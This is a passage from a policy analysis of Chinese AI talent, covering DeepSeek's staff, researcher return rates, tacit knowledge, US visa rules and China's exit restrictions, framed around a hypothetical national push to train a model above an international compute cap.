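| All OpenAI o1 authors | 4,403 | 338 |

Zegart and Johnston conclude that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were arguably more established academically than their OpenAI counterparts, but they base this on comparing DeepSeek's most regular authors with everyone on OpenAI's list. Across both full lists, OpenAI's median is higher and its average is four times as high. Still, the figures show that DeepSeek's staff were not complete novices.

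By 2026 the median citation count for all DeepSeek authors had risen to 681, and the Key Team's to 1,200. (The update gives the Key Team's earlier median as roughly 700, while the original study gave 501.) Much of the rise probably came from citations of DeepSeek's own papers, since each citation of the V3 report counts for all its authors. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the same people had become better at training models.

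DeepSeek may also be unusual. Chinese journalist Lily Yu's interview with its founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes the company as relying on young domestic talent while other labs spent heavily on returnees. ByteDance and Tencent put veterans of American labs in charge of their model teams. The home-trained share could therefore be lower at other companies, at least among team leaders.

Conference records show that DeepSeek had a large pool to recruit from. The share of NeurIPS authors working at Chinese institutions more than tripled between 2019 and 2025. Applied to the whole 2025 conference, The Economist's figures imply about 9,500 authors in China and 8,200 in the United States. Most of those 9,500 have probably never worked on a large training run.

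### How the teams are spread

A recruiter cited in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) says that only about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on pre-training, and that fewer teams are persisting with it. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports the opposite trend, with three big companies from other parts of the tech industry now building their own models. Both could be right if weaker developers are giving up while rich newcomers join.

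Model size gives a rough check on the recruiter's figure. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro and a model from the food-delivery company Meituan have 1.6 trillion each. Several other Chinese developers have passed one trillion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports*. Size is an imperfect guide to capability, and a minimum of one trillion would exclude Zhipu's GLM-5. A fair estimate seems to be eight to twelve teams that can train a model within a year of the best American ones.

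The six best-known developers differ in what their staff have done and in how many have left:

- **ByteDance** has published the most about running large clusters. Nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, its model division, in a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent.
- **Alibaba** has lost the technical lead of Qwen, the head of Qwen's post-training and the chief architect of its cloud computing platform.
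- **Tencent** used its recruits from ByteDance to strengthen infrastructure, data and work on images. In July 2026 it merged its language and multimodal teams under Yao Shunyu, the researcher who came from OpenAI.
- **Moonshot** has kept its small staff unusually well, according to the recruiter.
- **Zhipu** has engineers with broad experience of Chinese chips, though for inference.
- **DeepSeek** credited about 465 researchers and engineers on its September 2026 model.

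DeepSeek is also growing quickly. In June it said it would at least double every department, and it advertised jobs in data-centre construction, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). In September it opened about 150 more positions, all in engineering rather than research. Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application* reports that these were for senior engineers with two to ten years of experience. If DeepSeek can fill these positions, China has a reserve of capable systems engineers outside the AI labs.

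A reasonable guess is that twelve Chinese companies have about 3,000 technical staff between them. The total would be about 2,000 if each had a team the size of Moonshot's, which named 168 people on Kimi K2, and about 5,600 if each were as large as DeepSeek is now. MIRI estimates 5,000 worldwide, of whom about 4,000 probably work for American companies, which would leave only about 1,000 in China. That is too low, since the contributor lists for Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's September model already contain about 810 people, without anyone from ByteDance, Tencent or Zhipu.

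When these people change jobs, they mostly stay in China. 冯 names four Key Team members who left DeepSeek between November 2025 and April 2026 for Xiaomi, Tencent, ByteDance and a self-driving company. A fifth researcher, whom Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026) ("The Most Powerful People in Chinese AI Data") describes as an early core member, now runs pre-training data at the social-media company Xiaohongshu. DeepSeek lost more than a tenth of its most regular authors in about six months, but they all stayed in China, and some of DeepSeek's tacit knowledge spread to its competitors.

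These departures also make author lists a poor guide to who works at a company. At least three of the four had left before the V4 paper appeared, but if the update counted the same 31 people, its Key Team still included all four.

### The shortage of five million

China's labour ministry was far more pessimistic, estimating that the country was short of more than five million AI professionals. The state newspaper People's Daily relayed the estimate in May 2025, according to The Business Times' *归国者* ("The Returnees").

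The estimate must consist mostly of jobs more ordinary than training frontier models, such as adapting existing models for factories, hospitals and offices. Five million is a thousand times MIRI's count of technical staff at the world's top AI companies. At about 340 people per project, it would be enough for nearly 15,000 projects the size of Llama 3. A newspaper survey of more than 100 Chinese companies also suggests that the demand is for more ordinary jobs, since nearly half said they lacked people who combined AI with other skills.

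A general shortage can still draw some people away from frontier work. In October 2026 a vice-president of Baidu left to lead an AI institute at a heavy machinery maker. OhmyNews' *빅테크 왕좌를 버린 인재들, 중국 AI 역사를 다시 쓰다* ("The Talents Who Gave Up Big Tech's Throne Are Rewriting Chinese AI History") reports that the head of Huawei's Pangu models founded a company that builds AI agents after concluding that competition over the underlying models was nearly over. Such people would get out of practice over several years, but a government planning a breakout could ask them to come back.

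Pay is better evidence of scarcity at the frontier. ChinaTechNews reports that specialists in pre-training, post-training and infrastructure at ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot routinely earn 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) a year or more in cash and shares. Recruiters think a senior DeepSeek researcher would now expect at least twice that. Employers don't offer such sums for skills that are easy to find. Many of these specialists have only three to five years of experience, so people who have led several generations of models must be rare.

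### What scarce chips did to experience

American export controls have limited Chinese developers' supply of advanced chips since 2022, and those developers also have less money than their American competitors. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some argue that having fewer chips and less money kept Chinese engineers from learning how to manage the largest training runs, while others argue that it made them better engineers.

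DeepSeek-V3 shows how large the gap in experience could be. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each fragment of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and fragment, pre-training took:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The forbidden model in the earlier worked example needs 5 × 10^26 operations, about 150 times as many as DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that V3's full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which 100,000 of the same chips would complete in about 28 hours. The training run had no irrecoverable jumps in the error curve, and the engineers never had to return to a saved copy of the model. That reflects well on them, but it gave them little practice in rescuing a run.

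Chinese developers have moved on to larger models since V3 in 2024. ByteDance has the most experience with large clusters, but its largest published run used about 12,000 chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that ByteDance was pre-training a model with as many as ten trillion parameters, possibly larger than Anthropic's Mythos 5. Reuters could not confirm the report, and TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) gives half that size. If ByteDance finishes a model of either size, perhaps a hundred or more people in China will have worked on a run of that scale, and arguments based on Chinese inexperience could be out of date by 2027.

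Companies can also hire people with the experience they lack. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* ("What Chinese Companies Offer AI Talent") describes ByteDance's recruitment of Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on the Gemini models, as an attempt to build skill faster. A few leaders like him can warn a team about mistakes they have seen elsewhere, but their engineers still have to learn how their own cluster fails.

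Evidence also supports the claim that scarcity improved Chinese engineering. Two researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, think that limits on computation likely prompted some of DeepSeek's innovations. Chan points to several methods that Chinese labs developed or improved to save computation, including DeepSeek's sparse attention, which Zhipu adopted, and a more efficient form of attention from Moonshot. The labs also trained their models on the output of American ones, which is called distillation, but Chan argues that this doesn't fully explain their progress.

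DeepSeek reported that V2, a sparse model, cost 42.5% less to train than its earlier model, which used every parameter for every token. In the worked example, an equal cut in computation would shorten the run from 145 days to about 83. But American developers also build sparse models, so a Chinese team would no longer gain the full advantage over them.

DeepSeek is also weak evidence that scarcity produces skill. Before its first successes it had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, more than any other Chinese company outside the technology giants. The $6 million often quoted as the cost of V3 covers only the final training run, and experts put the true cost of the computation closer to half a billion dollars, according to Zegart and Johnston. If scarcity by itself produced skill, the best work should have come from start-ups with fewer chips. It seems more likely that DeepSeek had enough chips to experiment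 freely but not so many that it could waste them. Teams that ran short of chips and gave up don't appear in the record.

Both claims are partly true, because they concern different skills. Chinese engineers have had a lot of practice at getting more from limited hardware, which would be most useful in a covert breakout or just above a low cap. They have had less practice at keeping 100,000 chips working, which matters most in an open breakout. The difference favours the United States somewhat, because Chinese labs publish many of their methods for saving computation and American engineers can copy them, while experience of running very large clusters is harder to pass on in a paper.

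### One national run

A government in a hurry might combine the best people and chips from all these companies. The case for combining the chips is strong, because if four companies each trained their own model on a quarter of the chips in the worked example, each run would take 580 days instead of 145.

Separate runs offer some protection against failure, but they take much longer. If any attempt has a 30% chance of failing halfway through and having to start again, a single run on all the chips would take about 176 days on average, including restarts. Two parallel runs on half the chips each would take at least 290 days.

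The government would have less reason to combine the people, because DeepSeek alone credits enough researchers and engineers for a project the size of Llama 3. The government could give one company the chips and have nearly the whole team on the first day. A few dozen specialists from elsewhere, such as ByteDance's infrastructure engineers or Huawei's experts on Ascend, would still help.

The team would also gain from other companies' data. Public text is nearly exhausted, according to Z Finance, and developers increasingly buy or generate material that competitors don't have. Z Finance lists 11 people who run training data at eight companies. One training run would need only one or two of them in charge, so the project could replace a leader who failed or fell ill.

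A full merger would delay work because each company has its own training software, and an engineer who knows how one system fails would have to relearn much of that on another. Teams can also lose the habits that made them effective. DeepSeek's research staff have only two levels, Liang and everyone else, and its managers don't expect overtime, because Liang thinks that tired people make poor decisions and waste computation. 冯 reports that Liang told a meeting of investors that the stability of his team was a core interest on which he could not give way. DeepSeek's way of working would be hard to preserve in a national project with officials from several ministries.

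Recent reorganisations suggest that some leaders would leave if they could. In March 2026 Alibaba's cloud division told Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, that it planned to split his team into separate groups for pre-training, post-training, text, images and speech. He announced his resignation the next day, according to OhmyNews. Two senior researchers at Tencent resigned or began to leave in the months after its merger, though the ChinaTechNews report doesn't establish that they did so because of the merger. In a national emergency the government could probably stop people from resigning, but it would be harder to make them work well for a leader they had not chosen.

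The companies could do the preparatory research separately, since small experiments need few chips and different teams are likely to try different ideas. The government could then choose the best design and give most of the country's chips to the team behind it. Moving a few dozen people would take weeks, whereas merging a dozen organisations could take many months and might drive away the leaders the project most needed.

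## How many researchers return to China, and what do they bring?

Chinese teams have had little practice with the largest clusters, and researchers who return from American labs could bring some of that experience. Only about 2% of established Chinese-origin researchers in the United States seem to leave for China each year. But a few of them go directly into top jobs, and ByteDance and Tencent have each put someone from an American lab in charge of building their models. Their unpublished know-how could save a breakout team some months if the forbidden model went beyond anything others had described, and much less time if it didn't.

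### Four figures for four groups

Published return rates range from 10% to 70%. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 people for six years, while The Economist compared one conference's 2019 authors with its 2025 authors. The Hoover Institution looked only at people credited on DeepSeek's papers.

In April 2026, three headhunters in China and San Francisco told the Financial Times that they had helped more than 30 AI researchers move from the United States to China in the previous twelve months. They had arranged fewer than ten such moves the year before, according to 이 in *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’* ("A 17-Year Google Researcher and a Key OpenAI Figure Also Go to China").

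| Source | People counted | Size of the group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Zhuang | Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors at American institutions in 2019 | 100 | By 2025, 10 in China, 87 still at American institutions, 3 elsewhere |
| The Economist | Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad | Unpublished; at most about 200 in 2019 and 800 in 2025 | 12% back in China in 2019, 28% in 2025 |
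| Hoover Institution | DeepSeek authors with careers in more than one country | Unpublished; at most 126 | 70.3% ended up in China |
| Financial Times, relayed by 이 | Moves that three headhunters arranged | No total | More than 30 in twelve months |

The upper limits in the table come from subtraction. Hoover found institutions for 271 DeepSeek authors, of whom 145 had never worked outside China, leaving 126 who had. In 2025 about 2,000 authors in The Economist's sample had Chinese first degrees. Three-fifths of such authors had continued their studies in China, so no more than about 800 can have gone abroad for a graduate degree.

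Only Sheehan and Zhuang measured how often established researchers leave. Ten of the 100 researchers in their sample left in six years, or about 1.7% a year. Because the sample is small, the true six-year figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. If the 1.7% rate applied to the 2,900 to 3,700 Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors now at American institutions, 50 to 65 of them would leave for China each year.

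The headhunters' 30 moves fall well within that range, so the count alone is not evidence of an exodus. The increase from fewer than ten may be evidence of one, but the three headhunters could also have won more business without more people moving overall. Sheehan and Zhuang's data end in 2025, so they would miss any surge since then.

The Economist's 28% is probably too high for Chinese researchers with foreign degrees in general, because it counts only people who publish at the conference. Researchers who join secretive American labs may stop publishing, while those who become professors in Beijing need conference papers for promotion. The Economist warns of this bias. Its 2019 figure is also based on very few people, since 12% of at most 200 is no more than 24.

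Hoover's 70.3% is a different kind of number because it describes people at DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and almost everyone who works there has ended up in China, wherever they were before. Some of the other 30% may be interns who later went abroad, but errors in the publication catalogue probably account for many. The 2025 study by Zegart and Johnston lists four DeepSeek authors who apparently never studied or worked in China, including one at Intel in Britain. It also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and made his career in China.

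### How the figures fit together

A low leaving rate is compatible with the two higher figures, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers had foreign graduate degrees in 2019, with 880 working in the United States and 120 back in China. Over the next six years, a tenth of the 880 return to China. During the same period, 600 younger Chinese students finish graduate degrees in the United States, and 240 of them return soon afterwards.

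| Group | In the United States in 2025 | In China in 2025 | Share in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 who had returned by 2019 | 0 | 120 | 100% |
| 880 established in the United States in 2019 | 792 | 88 | 10% |
| 600 new graduates | 360 | 240 | 40% |
| All 1,600 | 1,152 | 448 | 28% |

The share of researchers in China rises from 12% to 28% in The Economist's data, although only 10% of the established researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's data have left. Most of the new returnees are recent graduates.

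Suppose 40 of the 448 returnees work for one Chinese company, alongside 120 researchers who never left China. The company has hired fewer than a tenth of all the returnees, but they make up a quarter of its researchers. Every employee who has worked abroad is now in China, so the company's return rate is 100%. If a faulty catalogue wrongly listed 17 of the other 120 as having worked abroad and still being there, the rate would appear to be 40 out of 57, or 70%.

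The 40% for new graduates is just the value that makes the example work, and evidence on the real figure conflicts. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint reports that about 6,700 Chinese citizens received American research doctorates in the year to June 2024, and that four in five of them intended to stay. That figure comes from an annual government census of doctorates in all fields. The article also cites a 2025 LinkedIn survey in which 59% of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students overseas planned to go home, up from 38% a year earlier. The survey includes students outside the United States, and LinkedIn users may be unusually interested in changing jobs.

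Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that a doctoral student at the University of Texas guessed that about 30% of the AI researchers around them go back to China. If only 20% of the new graduates in the example returned, the overall share in China would be 20.5%. Publication bias could explain the gap between that and The Economist's 28%, so the true figure is probably in between.

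### People who never leave

Reports of a "reverse brain drain" often mix returnees with people who never went abroad. Ma and Yang found that 69% of NeurIPS authors whose first degree was from China were working there in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. The Economist reports similar figures, 68% and 58%, and about a third for 2019.

Most of those authors built their careers at home. Of every 100 in 2025, about 60 had continued their studies in China. If the other 40 all took graduate degrees abroad and 28% of them returned, about 11 of the 68 now working in China would be returnees, or one in six.

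Fewer students also seem to be applying abroad. A careers adviser at Tsinghua University told the Financial Times that about half of its engineering graduates applied for American doctorates before the pandemic, but only around 20% do now. This is one person's estimate for one university, but Tsinghua produced 4% of authors at NeurIPS in 2025, four times as many as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the leading American source. The 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI scholars moving to the United States includes people from every country, and Fortune reports that the decline sped up sharply in the latest year.

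Recent figures can't show how many of today's students will eventually return to China. China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas*, an experimental website, tracks AI researchers with Chinese affiliations and lists 1,480 people in its 2025 cohort, compared with 164 in its 2015 cohort. According to the site, many people in the younger cohorts are still in postdoctoral posts or first jobs, while those in the older cohorts have had time to return. So a low return rate among people who left China in 2023 could still rise.

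A student who stays in China would at first help a Chinese breakout less than a returnee would, because the student has never seen how an American lab works. The effect on the United States comes later, when American labs have fewer mid-career engineers to hire. That shortage would make little difference to an American breakout in 2027 but could slow one in 2035.

### Why some go back and most stay

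Many returnees give ordinary reasons for going back. Young researchers who had recently returned, or had moved between the two countries, told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families outweighed fierce competition and long hours. A Princeton student considering ByteDance told Nikkei Asia that people could work at the frontier of AI in China too. ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and the video company Kuaishou all had recruiting booths at the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego.

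Authority may matter more to senior people. Mint reports that several returnees told the Wall Street Journal that being Chinese had made it harder for them to reach leadership positions in America. Chinese companies have offered some of them whole research divisions to run. Five of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees became professors at leading Chinese universities, two founded companies and two took leadership roles at large technology firms. Of the 87 who stayed, 40 are professors, a similar proportion, but only three founded companies. The numbers are tiny, but returnees seem to get to run companies and divisions sooner than those who stay.

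Fear also pushes people to leave. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin working in the United States, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving. The survey covered science in general, so its results don't translate directly into AI departures. But far more people must think about leaving than actually leave, given how few of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 have gone.

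Silicon Valley pay packages are often two or three times as large as Chinese ones, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). But when Meta announced in April 2026 that it would lay off a tenth of its staff, Beijing headhunter Allen Sun booked a trip to California, and some of his clients had authorised him to match or exceed American salaries. Both accounts are probably right, since companies may pay American rates for the few people they most want and much less for everyone else.

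The Chinese government's Qiming Plan for attracting researchers offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000), along with research grants and help with housing. Specialists at leading Chinese AI companies can earn more than ten times that salary, so the plan is more likely to sway academics than people who run training jobs.

Researchers who stay in America often have houses and children in school there. They tend to have better working hours and, at the large labs, more chips. Lu Zhang, the founder of the investment firm Fusion Fund, thinks Silicon Valley is still the best place to find colleagues and mentors and to test a new idea quickly, according to 이. Semafor reports that Beijing restricts foreign travel by some AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, so returning to China may be hard to reverse.

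### Three careers

**Yang Zhilin** graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author of several widely cited papers. He founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. He could bring research judgement and contacts with influential scientists, but probably little inside knowledge of how American companies train their latest models, because he was a student for most of his time in America and the largest training runs have changed greatly since. Moonshot's staff must have learned how to train the Kimi models mostly by training them.

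**Wu Yonghui** had a much longer career in industry. He studied at Nanjing University and the University of California, Riverside, joined Google in 2008 and stayed for 17 years. He worked on search ranking and machine translation, then helped develop Gemini as a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind. In February 2025 he joined ByteDance to lead fundamental research at Seed, reporting to the chief executive. According to VietTimes, he has since reorganised the research teams and divided resources between current models and long-term projects.

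Wu would know which of Google's ideas failed at scale and how its managers chose among ideas, information Google rarely publishes. But Google credited 1,135 people on Gemini 1.5 alone, so he can't know all of it in detail. Google also trains Gemini on its own chips, so much of what its engineers learned about keeping a cluster running would be of limited use on ByteDance's Nvidia chips.

**Yao Shunyu**, born in 1998, studied at Tsinghua and then did a doctorate at Princeton, where he worked on ReAct, a method that lets a language model alternate between reasoning and using tools such as a search engine. He joined OpenAI in 2024 and worked on Operator, which controls a computer, and Deep Research, which gathers sources and writes reports. Tencent hired him in December 2025 and put him in charge of its language models and AI infrastructure.

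His experience is more recent than Yang's and narrower than Wu's. Anyone can read the ReAct paper, but OpenAI's record of which tasks and scoring methods improved its agents is internal. A government that broke out by giving an existing model more reinforcement learning would want that record. Tencent's infrastructure staff now report to him, but neither project would have taught him much about diagnosing faults on 100,000 chips.

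Some returnees work in fields other than language models. One researcher who had contributed to GPT-4 at OpenAI founded a robotics company in Shenzhen in 2024 to be near China's hardware suppliers. Others soon leave the companies that recruited them. VietTimes reports that a senior researcher whom Tencent recruited from a Singapore lab in February 2026 had left by the end of November.

### How far tacit knowledge moves with people

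Tacit knowledge, such as knowing when to change a model's settings halfway through a training run, comes from practice. This makes it different from a secret like the settings of an unreleased model, which could be copied onto one sheet of paper and stolen. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute gives the example of recognising which research questions are most useful, and told Times Higher Education that this is the kind of transfer she would worry about strategically.

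In a classic study, the sociologist Harry Collins looked at laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser in the early 1970s. He found that none succeeded from written sources alone, and that those that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one.

Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang and two colleagues looked for a similar effect among scientists who returned to China between 2003 and 2022, using more than 600,000 papers from selective journals, mostly in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reports in *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* that local scientists who wrote their first paper with a returnee gained about 8% on a citation-based measure of quality that year and about 15% after three years. Ru, Tang and their colleagues compared scientists who already had co-authors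 abroad, to separate the effect of returnees from that of international collaboration in general.

At a typical institution, one more returnee was associated with a gain of about 17% even among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee. That figure is harder to interpret, because an institution that is improving for other reasons may also attract more returnees. Citations can also rise because a returnee knows what the editors of elite journals like, and that knowledge would not help with a training run.

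The study also found that chemists who returned to China outperformed similar colleagues who stayed in America, while life scientists who returned fell behind theirs. If the same holds in AI, a returnee's value depends heavily on the team and equipment available in China. An expert on 100,000-chip clusters could teach colleagues only part of the job on a 10,000-chip cluster.

DeepSeek is evidence that a team can do without much of this knowledge. Of the 49 authors with American affiliations in the 2025 study, 31 had spent only one year in the United States, too short for a doctorate. The 49 had been at 65 institutions, including universities, hospitals and companies, with no more than three at any one institution. Even if the catalogue were accurate, that would look like ordinary academic exchange, with no sign of a group bringing home one lab's methods. According to The Economist, none of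 R1's core contributors had a foreign degree.

### What China can learn without them

A team in China can already learn a lot from published papers, and can skip pre-training by starting from an open model. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can transfer some of that model's abilities even if its owner has published nothing about how it works.

Distillation is of limited use in a breakout because it needs a stronger model to copy, and a team trying to surpass every existing model has none. Papers and open models mostly show what worked. A returnee who remembers six designs that looked good in small tests but failed in large ones can save a team from trying them again. Such memories are probably more valuable now than when Yang was a student, because American labs now publish so little about their best models.

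Each additional returnee adds much less, however. One experienced returnee might catch a mistake that would otherwise delay the first section's hypothetical project by about two and a half months. A second from the same lab would probably catch the same mistake, and so save far less time. A handful of people from different American labs could give China most of the benefit, perhaps one to three months saved on a model beyond the published frontier. For a model just above a cap as low as MIRI's, public sources already describe nearly everything the team would need, so returnees might save only days or weeks.

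These estimates assume that the right people move, and they may not. An analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore expects elite researchers and executives to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," the analyst writes in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). For frontier training, that layer includes what infrastructure engineers have learned from keeping the largest American clusters running. Wu and Yao can tell their new colleagues what to build, but without some of those engineers, China would have to learn for itself how clusters of 100,000 chips fail.

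## How do the two governments restrict where researchers work?

The United States mainly limits which researchers may enter and stay. Its visa rules slow the supply of new researchers over several years but do little to stop anyone from going home. China increasingly limits who may leave, and its officials now require some AI staff to get permission before any trip abroad.

### Student visas and the 2020 proclamation

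Researchers from China usually arrive in the United States as students. After graduating in science or engineering, they can work for up to three years without a work visa. The State Department can refuse or revoke student visas. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said his department would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or studying in critical fields. Three months later President Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice as many as were then in the country. Applicants deciding where to do a five-year doctorate would not know which policy to expect.

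Trump signed Proclamation 10043 in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or received funding from an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian research for its armed forces. Undergraduates and permanent residents are exempt. The government has never published a full list of the institutions, so applicants can't be sure whether the ban covers them.

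CSET estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year. The State Department can also use it to revoke the visas of people already in the country, and it had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation by September 2020. President Biden kept the proclamation in force.

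### The H-1B fee

The H-1B is the main work visa for graduates hired by American companies. Companies compete for about 85,000 new H-1Bs a year, but universities and nonprofit research institutes are exempt from that cap. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for workers outside the United States. The payment doesn't apply to students who change to an H-1B without leaving the country or to workers who extend one, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee*.

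By early October 2026, courts had stopped the government from collecting the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. In June Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee (CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). Trump extended it on 18 September for another year. On 30 September a federal court in California blocked the immigration agencies from enforcing it until they go through formal rulemaking (National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*). The government had appealed against Sorokin's ruling and said it would collect the payment if it won.

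Even if the $100,000 fee returned, it would be a minor expense for a frontier lab, equal to about five weeks' pay for a researcher who earns $1 million a year. But it could exceed the annual salary of a postdoctoral researcher hired from abroad by a university. The fee would therefore do more to reduce the number of people who might later join a lab than to stop the lab from hiring someone it wants now.

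In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a separate fee of $103,265 that would affect the labs more directly. It would apply to petitions under the annual cap, including those for foreign students already in the country, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*. The department had not issued a final rule by early October.

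A December 2025 rule also probably helps the labs by favouring better-paid workers in the lottery for capped visas. An applicant at the highest of four wage levels for the occupation and area gets four entries, and one at the lowest level gets one. Hindustan Times reports that registrations fell by nearly 40%, which further improves the odds for the remaining applicants. Labs can also apply for O-1 visas, which are for people of extraordinary ability and have no annual cap.

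The White House says its 2025 proclamation cut registrations from the largest IT outsourcing firms by 92% and requests for visas processed at consulates abroad by nearly 97%. It published these figures to defend the policy, and the first covers companies that employ few frontier researchers. The fee appears to have deterred employers, but the figures don't measure how many AI researchers the United States lost.

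### Green-card queues

A green card grants permanent residence in the United States. The law provides about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year and generally limits people born in any one country to 7% of them. A Canadian citizen born in Shanghai therefore still waits in the Chinese queue, unless their spouse was born elsewhere.

In October 2025 the State Department was issuing green cards to Chinese-born people with advanced degrees who had joined the queue before April 2021, a wait of about four and a half years. In the category for extraordinary ability, the wait was nearly three years. Employers can usually keep renewing a worker's H-1B during the wait, but a worker who loses the job normally has only 60 days to find another sponsor or leave.

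The queue's main effect on established researchers is to leave them dependent on an employer and the government for years, which makes an offer from China more attractive. It also delays the citizenship they would need for a security clearance, but it keeps few of them out of the United States.

### Sharing technology inside the United States

American export controls can restrict a foreign researcher's work without affecting their visa. Under the Export Administration Regulations, an employer who gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's country. The Commerce Department determines that country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a Shanghai-born Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule doesn't cover green-card holders, refugees, published information, or basic research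 that the researchers intend to publish.

The employer needs a licence only if the technology is controlled for the country in question. For Chinese citizens, controlled technology includes some used to design and make chips. Most software and know-how for training language models is not on the control list, so a Chinese citizen at an American AI lab can normally see the training code without a licence. The department's special 2022 controls on AI chips exempt deemed exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the parameters of the most capable unpublished models to the list, but four months later the Trump administration said it would rescind that rule.

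If the department put frontier training software on the list, labs would have to get licences for their Chinese staff without green cards, keep them away from the code or lose them. The invented lab of 1,000 people had between 75 and 245 non-citizens from China, and the rule would affect those without green cards.

The United States has no general system of exit permits for AI researchers. The closest equivalent is an October 2022 rule requiring American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting certain advanced chip production in China. Some engineers left Chinese chip companies when it took effect. The rule does not stop an American from training language models for a Chinese company.

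### Permission to leave China

In March 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States for fear of leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. The same month, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some research staff.

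By May 2026, China's travel advice had become a requirement for some people. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes a list of founders, researchers and executives who need approval to go abroad. Officials add people based on how important their work is to the country, regardless of rank or employer. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state firms, but it is unusual to restrict people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The report does not establish how many people are on the list.

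According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also need approval to travel, even for short trips. Officials reportedly plan to add more people. It's unclear whether the same standard applies to every family, according to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site. Controlling relatives' travel may make officials more willing to approve business trips, since a researcher whose children are in Beijing is likely to come back.

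A new Chinese regulation on exit and entry took effect on 15 September. Article 4 of the State Council's text, published by Xinhua, lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if that person has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article limits bans for some other offences to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for these technology violations. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but Article 6 lets them withhold notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

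China's immigration administration says the regulation won't restrict normal travel, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). Chinese officials also told reporters that some people had left the country improperly and then illegally transferred technology, according to UDN's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門* ("China's New Exit-Entry Rules Take Effect on 15 September"). But Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, told ETV Bharat in *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that officials define national security so broadly that people could easily face bans without even the basic protections in the text.

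Newtalk's claim that the regulation is the legal basis for the wider travel curbs is only partly convincing, because the technology clause requires a breach of the rules. It would not cover a spouse who wants to go on holiday to Japan. China's 2012 exit and entry law already lets central departments stop people from leaving if they think the departure may endanger national security or interests. The new clause is more useful against people like the founders of Manus, whom officials could accuse of moving technology abroad without a licence.

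### Manus and MiroMind

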